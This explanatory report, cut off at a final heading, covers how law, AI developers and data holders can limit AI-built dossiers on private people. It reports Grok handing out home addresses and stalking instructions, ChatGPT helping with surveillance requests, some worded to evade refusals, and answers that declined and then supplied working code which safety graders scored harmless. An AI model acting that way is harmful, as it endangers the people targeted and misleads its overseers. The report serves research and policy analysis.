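Defamation law is more promising when a dossier is wrong, because a false statement to a single client can be enough. In the 1970s the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that a Vermont builder, Greenmoss, had filed for bankruptcy, when in fact one of Greenmoss's former employees had. The US Supreme Court upheld $350,000 in damages in 1985, reasoning that a confidential report sold to a few customers deserves less free-speech protection than public debate. An AI agent that attributes one John Smith's bankruptcy to another makes the same mistake. But victims can sue only if they find out about the false statement, and they have no defamation claim if the dossier is true.

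### Faces in Illinois

Illinois is the main American exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, even from a photograph anyone can see online. Victims can sue the company themselves, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately.

The Act has restrained Clearview more than the European fines have. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies and individuals throughout the United States, so ordinary private investigators can't buy it.

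A separate class action against Clearview has gone less well. The company could not afford a large payout, so the lawyers negotiated a 23 percent share of its value, then worth about $52 million. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted a representative of the nationwide class to agree to it, and called that class's benefits "meager".

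The Act doesn't cover names, addresses or relationships, so most of a dossier falls outside it. If an agent sends a photograph to a face-search site, that site is responsible for the scan. The law is less clear if the model itself compares two photographs and concludes that they show the same woman. The company would argue that a general-purpose model does not measure face geometry, and a court would need evidence about how the model works.

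### Stalking and doxxing

Federal stalking law applies to someone who intends to harass, intimidate or injure a person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes, and whose conduct causes reasonable fear or serious distress. It requires a pattern of at least two acts. Ordering one dossier would not normally be enough, although a prosecutor could use the order as evidence alongside later visits or messages. The seller would be guilty only if it knowingly helped, and a seller that doesn't ask why customers want a dossier will know little about their plans.

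Doxxing means publishing someone's personal details so that others will harass them. California makes it a misdemeanour to distribute such details electronically with the intent to put the person in fear and bring about unwanted contact or harassment. Since 2024 Illinois has let victims sue. Texas makes it a crime to post a person's home address or phone number in order to cause harm. These laws target whoever spreads the information, so a service that sells an address to one customer would rarely break them.

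The requirement of bad intent protects journalists, tenants who name a landlord, and people who repeat an address without thinking. It also means the laws don't cover the work of identifying someone, so a person can spend months unmasking an anonymous critic and commit no offence until they publish.

### Free speech

States cannot simply forbid people to compile and sell true public facts. In Sorrell v. IMS Health, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted pharmacies from selling prescription records for use in drug marketing. The Court objected that the law let researchers and others use the same records, and so burdened particular speakers and their message. It suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, as federal health-privacy rules do.

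That part of Sorrell makes it hard to draft a rule on dossiers. A ban that applied only to investigators, or only to AI, might be struck down for singling them out, while a broader ban would also cover newspapers and biographers. Lower courts have blocked narrower rules too. In 2016 a blogger angry about California's gun laws used public sources to compile the home addresses of legislators who had voted for them. Legislators invoked a state law that let officials demand removal, and in 2017 a federal judge blocked its use against the blogger because it probably violated the First Amendment.

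Other cases give states more room to regulate. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld limits on the sale of marketing lists drawn from credit files, because the lists concerned private matters. In 2021 an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's free-speech defence, treating the making of a faceprint as partly conduct. These decisions suggest that a state can more easily regulate how a company gets or processes information, and to whom it sells private reports, than stop anyone from publishing a fact.

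### Before harm or after

The rules differ in whether anyone has to act before a client receives the dossier.

| Rule | When it applies | Main weakness in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR legal basis | Before the search | The seller may be abroad |
| GDPR duty to inform | By delivery of the dossier | Only the seller knows that it owes a notice |
| AI Act scraping ban | Before building a face database | Does not cover a search for one person |
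| Illinois biometric law | Before a face scan | Does not cover names and addresses |
| Defamation | After a false statement reaches the client | A true dossier gives no claim |
| Stalking and doxxing laws | After threatening conduct or publication | The seller rarely has the required intent |

Although the GDPR applies early, regulators usually enforce it late because they tend to wait for a complaint. They could buy a dossier on a consenting volunteer, much as Cox bought the phone location, and see whether the seller asks for a reason or sends a notice.

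Compensation comes later still, and its scope in Britain is uncertain. In *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), the UK Supreme Court is considering whether data-protection claims must reach a threshold of seriousness. The claimants are 432 current and former police officers whose pension statements, which included their dates of birth and national insurance numbers, went to out-of-date addresses. If there is a threshold, someone who discovers that a stranger bought a file on them, but has so far suffered only worry, may be unable to sue unless something worse happens.

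## Can AI developers stop their models from being used this way?

A dossier service that ignores European regulators still needs a model to run its agent on. If it rents one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that company can refuse its requests or close its account without going to court. Developers can write rules into their terms of use, train models to refuse, limit what their search features return, monitor accounts and ban some, and give approved professionals wider access than the public. Tests suggest most of the big chatbots refuse to give a stranger someone's home address, but they are much less likely to refuse a request for a profile of them. None of these measures controls a model that runs on the user's own computer.

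### What the rules forbid

Of the main developers' rules, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most specific on this subject. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Users may not "unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity", or compile dossiers, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This rule allows a process server to use Claude to find a defendant but prohibits a stalker from using it to find a former partner.

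Another of Anthropic's rules forbids, whatever the purpose, tracking people without their consent through their movements, associations or online activities, even by analysing data collected earlier. Read literally, this covers almost any dossier. The policy makes exceptions for journalism and for legal research by police and courts, among others. It does not mention private investigators, but it also says it doesn't ban any industry outright, so they can't be sure which ordinary jobs it allows.

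A third rule covers selling profiles, as the service in the test case does. It bans building profiles for sale from several sources without the subjects' awareness and agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Selling a dossier therefore breaks this rule only if the dossier serves some other banned use. The service never asks customers why they want a dossier, so it can't know whether it is complying.

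OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, depend more on the kind of information. They ban attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They don't define "private", so a company that reads only public pages could argue, as it would under California's Delete Act, that its dossiers contain nothing private. That argument would fail if the agent had inferred an affair, which is sensitive by any definition. Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval, so a skip tracer using its models on an immigration contract would probably have to ask first.

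Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" but lets Google make exceptions where benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the chatbot Grok, bans "stalking, doxing, or phishing" without defining them.

Anthropic's policy also has a rule that could have helped the job applicant whose dossier falsely said she had inflated an award. A company that uses Claude to screen or reject candidates must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the candidate that AI was involved. The rule applies to an employer's own staff, whom neither the Fair Credit Reporting Act nor California's licensing law covers. But it exempts internal research that doesn't go as far as a recommendation, and a recruiter could argue that a dossier is exempt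 for that reason. The applicant has no contract with Anthropic, so she would have to rely on Anthropic to enforce the rule.

### Asking for an address

The Grok case shows how little a written rule can achieve by itself. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) already banned stalking and doxing when the news site Futurism tested Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) reports that Futurism staff gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, in some cases adding only the word "address".

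Ten of Grok's answers immediately gave the person's current home address, seven gave an old home address, and four gave a work address. In a dozen cases Grok returned details of other people, often a list of people with similar names. It frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had requested. Grok refused outright only once, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests.

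With only 33 names, the true share of current addresses could be from about 17 to 47 percent. Wrong answers could also send an angry person to a stranger's door. Screenshots of the results show at least some of the addresses credited to a data broker, so Grok was partly passing on what people-search sites already sell. It saved the user the fee and the work of searching several crowded sites.

Futurism also asked Grok how a stalker would stalk a former partner, and Grok gave detailed instructions. The question itself mentioned stalking, so Grok could have refused without guessing the user's purpose. Similarly, xAI had said it would suspend users who made Grok undress women in photographs, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the company had done little to stop them.

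In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) asked four other chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, but Gemini and ChatGPT suggested sources when Sherman asked where else to find one. Gemini named several people-search sites and described the public records that contain addresses. ChatGPT listed general types of source, with more warnings, and named ten data brokers when Sherman asked for them.

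Sherman named no target, so the test shows how the chatbots react to the words "home address", not how they handle a search for a real person. The second answers also told Sherman little that a search engine would not. A rule against chatbots explaining that property records are public would be hard to defend. Grok is the more useful comparison because it did the search itself.

### Asking for a profile

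A request for a profile is harder to recognise as dangerous than a request for an address. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 consenting researchers who had published at a computer science conference. They gave various AI systems each person's name and main affiliation and asked for a profile. The table shows the percentage of requests each system declined.

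| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and reasoning | Deep research mode | Researchers' own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 or R1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen3 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | not tested | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 30 |

Refusals disappeared once the models could search the web. This may be partly because the researchers counted a run as a refusal whenever the model declined to answer. A model with no search tool may decline because it has no information about an obscure academic, so the high figures in the first column probably overstate how often the models refused for privacy reasons.

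Gemini's deep research mode, which carries out long searches and writes a report, declined all 30 requests. The same model declined only 3 percent of requests when it powered the researchers' own agent, which on average found 96 facts per person with 93 percent accuracy for less than $3. The restriction evidently came with Google's finished product, so a company that builds a dossier service directly on the model would not get it.

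Chen and colleagues also tried giving the models a standing instruction to refuse privacy-invading work. They tested four models on four kinds of task. In 15 of the 16 combinations the model never refused, and in the other it refused 7 percent of the time. This suggests that a company can't make its service safe by adding a paragraph of instructions to somebody else's model. The result doesn't rule out developers training better refusals, because training changes the model itself.

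These models are all old now, and newer ones may behave differently. But the more recent agent that Paleka and colleagues tested still wrote full dossiers, despite any refusals.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested a different kind of help, mostly with designing and building surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 110 requests through its public website while logged out, ranging from planning camera networks to profiling individuals. Half were plain requests, and half were worded to get around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent). Across both halves, it helped with 12 of the 17 requests about profiling, locating or unmasking individuals.

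OpenAI said in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that a model should never give detailed instructions for "violating personal privacy". Many of the answers Hussain collected seem to break that rule. For example, ChatGPT supplied a design for hidden microphones in an apartment when asked for one.

The 60 percent figure comes from requests Hussain chose to cover a wide range, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Hussain sent most requests only once and had one person judge the answers. An ordinary security contractor could have made some of the requests, such as one for camera coverage of a city's streets. Hussain accepts that much of the material is probably available elsewhere, and did not compare ChatGPT with a search engine. The extra risk comes mostly from ChatGPT collecting and adapting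 the material in one conversation, which would help an amateur more than a skilled engineer.

Refusals can also be misleading. In four answers, ChatGPT declined the request and then supplied working code for a narrower version of it. Two automatic graders that researchers often use to score safety tests rated all four answers as harmless. A developer that counts refusals to measure progress could therefore overestimate its model's safety.

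### Why the request rarely shows intent

A process server and a violent former husband would type the same request for a woman's address. A court file and perhaps a protective order would distinguish them, but the request contains neither.

The model could ask why the user wants to know, as ChatGPT did when it invited Sherman to explain if comfortable. Asking would make some people hesitate and would produce a record. It would not stop a determined liar, as the phone search sold through Microbilt showed.

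A developer might do better by looking at the whole conversation. Docusearch spoke to Liam Youens briefly, if at all, before selling him the address of Amy Boyer's workplace. A chatbot may have received weeks of a man's messages about his former wife before he asks where she lives. The developer therefore has evidence that people-search sites lack, but using it would require software to scan private conversations for signs of danger, which many users would dislike.

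Even a good detector would flag mostly harmless people, because most people who want an address mean no harm. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a private person's address and 10 of them are dangerous. If the detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, or about 50 people, only 9 of the 59 people it flags would be dangerous, roughly one in seven. These figures are invented, but the proportion would stay low unless the detector almost never made a mistake.

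The right response therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing to give 50 harmless users an address does little harm compared with giving one to 9 dangerous users. Banning those 50 users or reporting them to the police would be unfair, so a developer needs much more evidence before doing either.

Developers are justified in refusing to provide home addresses to anyone who hasn't been checked, because a process server can usually find the address in a professional database, while a person found by a stalker may be killed. A developer can build this refusal into its search feature, for example by dropping people-search sites from the results or removing residential addresses before the model reads a page. Neither measure requires guessing the user's intent. Gemini's first reply to Sherman ruled out both searching for home addresses and providing them, though a chatbot's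 description of its own limits is weak evidence of how Google built it.

Such a filter could block legitimate requests. A tenant may need a landlord's address to file a lawsuit, and many small businesses operate from a home. The filter would also miss other ways to find a person. Youens killed Boyer outside her workplace, and a model that withholds addresses might still name the dental office or school where someone works.

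### Monitoring and bans

Developers also look for misuse after it has started. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find it. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can warn users, slow their accounts down, or suspend them. Anthropic banned the account linked to S2T, for example. Hussain reports that OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China in February 2025. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass the results to Chinese authorities.

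In both cases the users were building a system over many sessions, which gave investigators plenty to examine. Someone who requests a single dossier leaves much less evidence, and the request may look like preparation for a business meeting. Subtasks that look harmless on their own are hard for any developer to detect.

Developers can more easily measure how many people an account researches than find out why. A detective who spends four hours on each case can handle about ten a week. An account that profiles 2,000 people a week is not doing a detective's ordinary work, and a developer could reasonably require an explanation. This would help against mass profiling by employers or political groups, but not against a stalker, who needs only one search.

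In the test case, the developer sees one business account sending thousands of names and knows nothing about the customers who supplied them. Only the service could check those customers. The developer could threaten to close the account unless the service checks them, which would put more pressure on the service than most of the laws discussed so far. But closing the account would also cut off every customer with a good reason to use the service, so the developer might hesitate.

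OpenAI once reviewed such services before they opened, but in November 2022, according to its policy's change log, it stopped requiring companies to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. Companies now need OpenAI's advance approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to build the models into their own products. A dossier service could therefore start selling without a review.

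Bringing back registration for every application would burden thousands of harmless companies. A narrower rule could cover only services that sell information about named people. Before anyone is harmed, the developer could ask how the service checks its customers and what it does about false statements. A dishonest company could describe itself as a sales tool, but that lie would give the developer a clear reason to ban it later.

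### Verified access for investigators

If developers refused more requests from the public, honest investigators would need some other way to do their work. Anthropic already lets researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards, through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, but its policy names no similar programme for investigators. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses, and an investigation firm could presumably ask for one.

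A scheme for investigators would first have to establish who the customer is. Anthropic has some experience with identity checks. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that an outside company, Persona, processes them and that some may include a live selfie. But that policy covers consumer accounts, not the commercial plans that an investigation firm or dossier service would normally use.

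The developer would then have to check the investigator's licence against the state's register, and keep checking in case the state revoked it. As with restricted databases, a licence doesn't show why the investigator wants the information, so the investigator would also have to give a reason for each search. Sometimes the developer could verify the reason easily. For example, a process server could enter a case number, and software could confirm that the person named in the search is a defendant. But an investigator looking for a witness before a lawsuit begins would have no case number.

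Finally, somebody would have to audit a sample of the searches, which requires a log of who looked for whom, as resellers of motor-vehicle records already must keep. In a scheme for investigators, the log would contain the names of witnesses, spouses and people in hiding, so it would be valuable to hackers. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the log separate from the search results and deleting it after a fixed period.

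A scheme limited to licensed investigators would exclude many people with good reasons to search. Britain and some US states don't license private investigators, though a developer could accept membership of the British investigators' code instead. Journalists have no licence and shouldn't need a government's permission to report. A woman who wants to know whether her violent former husband has moved to her town would also be excluded, unless a domestic-abuse charity could search on her behalf. The paperwork might deter small firms, giving larger ones an advantage.

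Verified customers can also misuse their access. Docusearch's president, for example, was a licensed investigator. Criminals can steal access too, as in a hacking case that Anthropic described in September 2026. They stole a company's API key, the code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from a verified investigation firm would be worth more than an ordinary one because the model would refuse fewer requests. The developer could limit the damage by tying each key to the firm's own computers and capping the number of searches.

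The most immediate problem with verified access is that investigators have little reason to apply for it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, models with ordinary web search wrote profiles without refusing, so investigators would be submitting a licence, a case number and an audit log to get what an ordinary account already provides. Verified access would matter only if developers first refused the public something that investigators need. The best candidates are home addresses and the names behind anonymous accounts. Researching a named person's career could stay open to everyone, since employers, reporters and people preparing for meetings do it every day.

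### Models that nobody monitors

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what users do with it or ban them. The developer can train the model to refuse requests to identify or track people, but users can retrain it to comply.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, neither DeepSeek's models nor Alibaba's Qwen3 declined any request made with ordinary web search.

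These models were also much worse at the job. With search and reasoning on, only 5 percent of the facts DeepSeek R1 reported were correct, compared with 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap shrank when the researchers supplied a better agent. With it, Qwen3 found about 19 facts per person, 78 percent of them correct, which was still well short of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. A refusal by a hosted model therefore had some value even if the user then switched to an open one, because the dossier would be thinner. But it would also contain more false statements, which is worse for the person described.

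That advantage lasts only until open models become good enough for the task. A user who wants to find someone's employer, relatives and home town doesn't need the best model available, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer later decides. Developers that publish weights could test how well a model profiles people before release, but removing the ability would be hard because the same skills let a model compare sources for a historian or a journalist.

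The effect depends on the user. A jealous man with no technical skill will probably use whichever chatbot is on his phone, and a refusal may stop him or send him to a people-search site that charges him and records the payment. A company has engineers who can set up an open model in a few days. If the service in the test case lost its account, it could switch to an open model and keep its website, prices and customers. It would still depend on a search engine to find pages and on websites to serve them.

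## Can the companies that hold the data and run the search tools stop it?

Websites, face-search companies and restricted databases can each limit what a dossier service learns, even one that runs an open model on its own computers. Most of their measures make large-scale searching slower or easier to notice but do little to stop a customer who wants one address. The best evidence about restricted databases comes from American police departments, where officers had to enter a reason for each licence-plate search but dozens allegedly still used the cameras to follow partners or former partners.

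### Limits on reading a website

A rate limit caps the number of pages one visitor can fetch in a given time. A login wall shows pages only to account holders, so the site can count the pages each account fetches and close accounts that fetch too many. X, formerly Twitter, introduced both in the summer of 2023. For a while, people had to log in to read any posts, and unpaid accounts could read only 600 a day, a cap the company soon raised.

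Suppose an agent needs 20 pages from a site for each dossier, the site lets each account read 1,000 pages a day, and a fake account costs $5 and lasts one day. Ten thousand dossiers would take 200 accounts and cost an extra $1,000, or ten cents per dossier. A customer with one target would need only 20 pages, well under the cap.

Rate limits matter more when the searcher has a name and wants to find that person's pseudonymous account. The pipeline that Lermen and colleagues tested compared each LinkedIn profile with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, so it needed posts from all of them. Hacker News lets anyone download its posts. On a site that didn't, collecting 50 pages from each of those accounts would take 4,450 fake accounts and cost about $22,000. A client might pay that to identify a whole forum's users, but probably not to find one critic.

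Scraping companies keep such costs down by renting household internet connections, so that their requests appear to come from thousands of ordinary visitors. Some also create fake accounts in bulk. Meta, which owns Facebook, sued the surveillance vendor Voyager Labs in January 2023, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on 600,000 users.

Search engines can do more than any single site. Wen and Li's agents usually named the right person once that person appeared in the search results. A search company also sees the whole series of queries about a name, while each site sees only requests for its own pages. Google already lets people ask it to remove results that show their home address or phone number. The page stays online and other search engines may still list it, but an agent that relies on Google would probably miss it.

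### What US courts have allowed

Websites have sued scrapers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids access to a computer "without authorization". The leading case began in 2017, when LinkedIn told hiQ Labs to stop copying public profiles. hiQ used the profiles to predict which employees might quit and sold the predictions to employers. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for hiQ in 2019, and again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The judges thought the law probably did not cover pages that anyone could read without a password. They also worried that companies like LinkedIn could otherwise create "information monopolies".

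Those were preliminary rulings, and hiQ later lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and having contractors use fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, avoided that outcome by staying logged out. In January 2024 a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from copying public Facebook and Instagram pages without an account, and Meta dropped the case. That May another California judge dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data. X does not own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge reasoned that it could not use state law to control who copied them.

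A login wall therefore changes a scraper's legal position as well as the number of pages it can read. The service in the test case reads only public pages, so under these decisions the sites have little legal recourse against it. If a site moved its profiles behind a login, the agent would need an account, and the company would have to accept terms that forbid scraping.

Small-scale reading would still be hard to punish. A company that sues under the anti-hacking law normally has to prove a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and twenty page views cost a website almost nothing. In 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had broken that law by having another company get into part of Ryanair's website, but the judge threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved enough loss.

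Newer lawsuits rely on a part of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. Reddit used it in October 2025 against SerpApi, a scraping company, and the AI search company Perplexity, among others. It alleged that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's results pages by evading Google's defences. Google sued SerpApi two months later. If courts accept the argument, evading a block could be unlawful even when anyone with a browser can read the page. A dossier service could then be liable if it made its agent's requests look like traffic from thousands of households.

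The limits also shut out people who study the sites. X ended free access for researchers' software in 2023, and its larger data packages started at a reported $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which newsrooms used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. The BBC team that sifted ten thousand Russian posts would have needed 17 days to read them through one account at 600 a day. Some sites also have a commercial reason for the limits, because they sell access to the same posts. Reddit, for example, licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI.

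The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to separate researchers from other scrapers by requiring the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access. A freelance reporter would probably not qualify for it.

### Face search

Clearview, one of the two best-known face-search companies, sells to police and other government agencies. The other, PimEyes, sells to anyone for about $30 a month and tells customers to search only for their own faces.

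PimEyes advertises its face search as a way for people to find their own pictures, but it doesn't check that customers search only for themselves. Since its business is comparing faces, it could ask each customer for a live selfie and refuse any photograph of someone else. People could still find their own pictures, but a stalker could no longer use the site to identify a stranger.

Restricting PimEyes searches would make some journalism harder. In 2023 a reporter used PimEyes to find recent photographs of Daniela Klette, a fugitive linked to the German militant group the Red Army Faction, months before police arrested her in Berlin. PimEyes could make exceptions for reporters, but it would then have to decide who counts as a reporter.

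In a 2024 demonstration, two Harvard students filmed strangers with camera glasses and sent the faces to PimEyes. A language model then picked names out of the pages PimEyes returned, and a people-search site supplied home addresses. The students did not release their program, but the public could buy every part of it.

Clearview's restriction to agencies protected people less than it might seem. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) summarises findings that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 US agencies, including public schools, had run searches. Agency leaders often did not know about the searches, some of which were for friends and family.

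InquiryIQ, the prototype that Clearview was testing in 2026, uses a face match to start a web investigation. According to Gulf News, which summarises a WIRED report, the agent works from names, locations and demographic details and looks for connections among its findings. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) calls this kind of product "identity intelligence". Clearview says it has not released the tool to police and that a person would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator learned something. That is plausible, because a detective browsing by hand may write down only the pages that helped.

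A wrong face match would fill the file with someone else's details, just as choosing the wrong profile does when an agent starts from a name. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a Louisiana theft warrant, and he spent six days in jail. He said he had never been to Louisiana. According to The New York Times, the identification came from Clearview, though the warrant mentioned only a "credible source". A file with Reid's real employer, address and friends would have made the false match look better supported.

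### Credentialing and search logs

A broker that runs a professional database typically checks an applicant's business and licence before opening an account, and may visit the office. Users choose a legally accepted reason for each search. The system records that reason, and the broker may later ask for supporting documents.

Criminals have passed the first check by looking like investigators or small businesses on paper. In 2005 the broker ChoicePoint disclosed that identity thieves had opened accounts this way. According to the Federal Trade Commission, they got records on more than 163,000 people, and ChoicePoint had accepted applicants who used mail drops as business addresses. The company paid $15 million. A few years later Hieu Minh Ngo, who lived in Vietnam, posed as a US private investigator and bought access to Americans' records through the company Court Ventures. He sold the records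 to identity thieves, and in 2015 a US court sentenced him to 13 years in prison. The bounty hunter's phone search passed a similar check with a false reason.

AI agents could make search records more complete, because software can log its steps more reliably than a busy person can. Thomson Reuters' *Professional-grade AI* advertises an agent that searches both professional records and the open web and leaves a traceable record of its actions. According to the company's *CLEAR Investigate features*, customers can export a list of every search and report the agent ran. Both are the seller's descriptions of its own product, and a log prevents misuse only if someone reads it.

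### What police did with licence-plate cameras

Credentialing and logs should work relatively well for police searches, because the employer knows who each officer is and the system records the search. An officer who misuses the system can lose a career or go to prison, while an investigator's client risks much less.

Flock Safety is the most prominent American seller of plate-reading cameras. Its more than 120,000 cameras record 20 billion scans a month, and officers can search the results without a warrant. By early August 2026, authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a partner, a former partner,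 a former partner's new partner or someone the officer wanted to meet.

*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving automated licence plate readers, including wrongful stops and use by people outside law enforcement. Police misuse of data predates these cameras. A decade ago, the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists in confidential databases (The Marshall Project, 2026).

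Police departments seldom discovered on their own that officers had misused license plate readers. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reviewed dozens of cases and found that internal investigations had uncovered only a few. Most came out after a victim complained, usually about stalking in general. In Milwaukee, two victims discovered nearly 180 searches of their plates by entering the numbers into Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects published search logs. Reporters found other cases by noticing odd patterns in such logs. The institute campaigns against warrantless plate searches and wants more restrictions, but its case list gives dates and places that anyone can check.

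Police misuse of search tools can continue for months or years before anyone stops it. Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up her car and her daughter's roughly 600 times, and the searches of her car lasted about 13 months. He had admitted to a single search in July 2024. When she asked for a restraining order in August 2025, the judge refused because she had no evidence of continuing abuse. That evidence was in search logs she couldn't get. State agents arrested him that November, and he died before trial. In Katy, Texas, an officer allegedly searched for a former partner more than 2,000 times over 11 months. A Louisiana sheriff's office fired a deputy for thousands of searches over several years, but only after a reporter asked about them.

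**Did requiring a reason deter anyone?** Flock required officers to enter a reason for each search. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that logs obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, contain reasons such as "LMAO", "idk" and random letters. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case. A Wisconsin officer, whom prosecutors accuse of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic, admitted labelling his searches "welfare" checks.

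Flock Safety then tried to improve the reasons officers give for searches. It told California agencies that it had blocked prohibited keywords from July 2025 and required officers to choose an offence type from December. But according to the ACLU, officers got past a keyword filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe", and the menu gives them a list of acceptable answers. Many choose "other". After the menu was introduced, an officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times in the first months of 2026, even though she had a protective order against him.

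Nobody has published misuse rates from before and after these changes, so the box may have deterred some improper searches. The known cases include only officers who went ahead, and knowing the rules made little difference to them. A Florida deputy who had met a woman on a TV set looked her up in the state's driver database and then set an alert on her license plate. He told investigators he knew it was illegal, according to *Footage Shows Cop Stalking Woman He Met on a TV Set* (Koebler, 2026).

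In April 2026 Flock offered police departments software that flags unusual searches, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches late at night. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Albany, Georgia, soon fired five officers after the software flagged their searches, and that Savannah fired six police employees for looking up friends and relatives and letting an outside officer use the system. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes more allegations across Georgia as agencies began checking.

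David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of misuse cases "infinitesimally small". If 50 officers had misused Flock, they would be about one in 2,800 of its 140,000 active users. But two Georgia departments together found 11 employees who had misused it soon after they started looking, so the true rate is probably much higher.

Only about a third of Flock's 7,000 client agencies had switched the software on by August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that the company will require it by 1 January, along with a criminal case number for every search. A case number is better than a one-word reason because a reviewer can look up the case and check whether the car is connected to it. Flock is also cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven. This limits how far back an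 officer can look but barely affects one who searches every day.

Review has weak points that would matter just as much in a commercial database:

- In some towns the person who reviews the searches is the police chief. Bakely's former boyfriend held that job.
- An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track an ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log would have named the wrong person.
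- San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a victim of domestic violence on behalf of her abuser. Checking the user's identity does nothing about whoever receives the answer.
- Flock's newer AI tool can search for people by how they move, with no plate or name, according to Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*. Software that counts searches for one plate might miss this.

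Victims may also find it harder to check for themselves. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police response saying that since December 2025 the logs shared across the network have left out plate numbers and officers' names. Flock says this protects officers and investigations, a reason with some force because a published plate number can warn a suspect. Notifying the car's owner after a delay would better protect both the investigation and the owner's ability to check. US law already requires something similar for wiretaps, whose targets normally receive notice within 90 days after the order ends.

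### Why a single address is harder to catch

Officers who tracked someone's car had to search repeatedly because its location changed, and reviewers could find that pattern. A home address stays the same for years, so a stalker who buys one from a restricted database needs only one search, which leaves no such pattern.

Suppose an auditor checks 2 percent of all searches at random and always recognises an improper one. The auditor would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of catching an officer who runs 600 improper searches, but only a 2 percent chance of catching a skip tracer who runs one. Checking every address search would close that gap, but someone would have to confirm the reason given for each one, for instance by matching the person's name to a court case before the database releases the address.

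### Paying someone to remove the data

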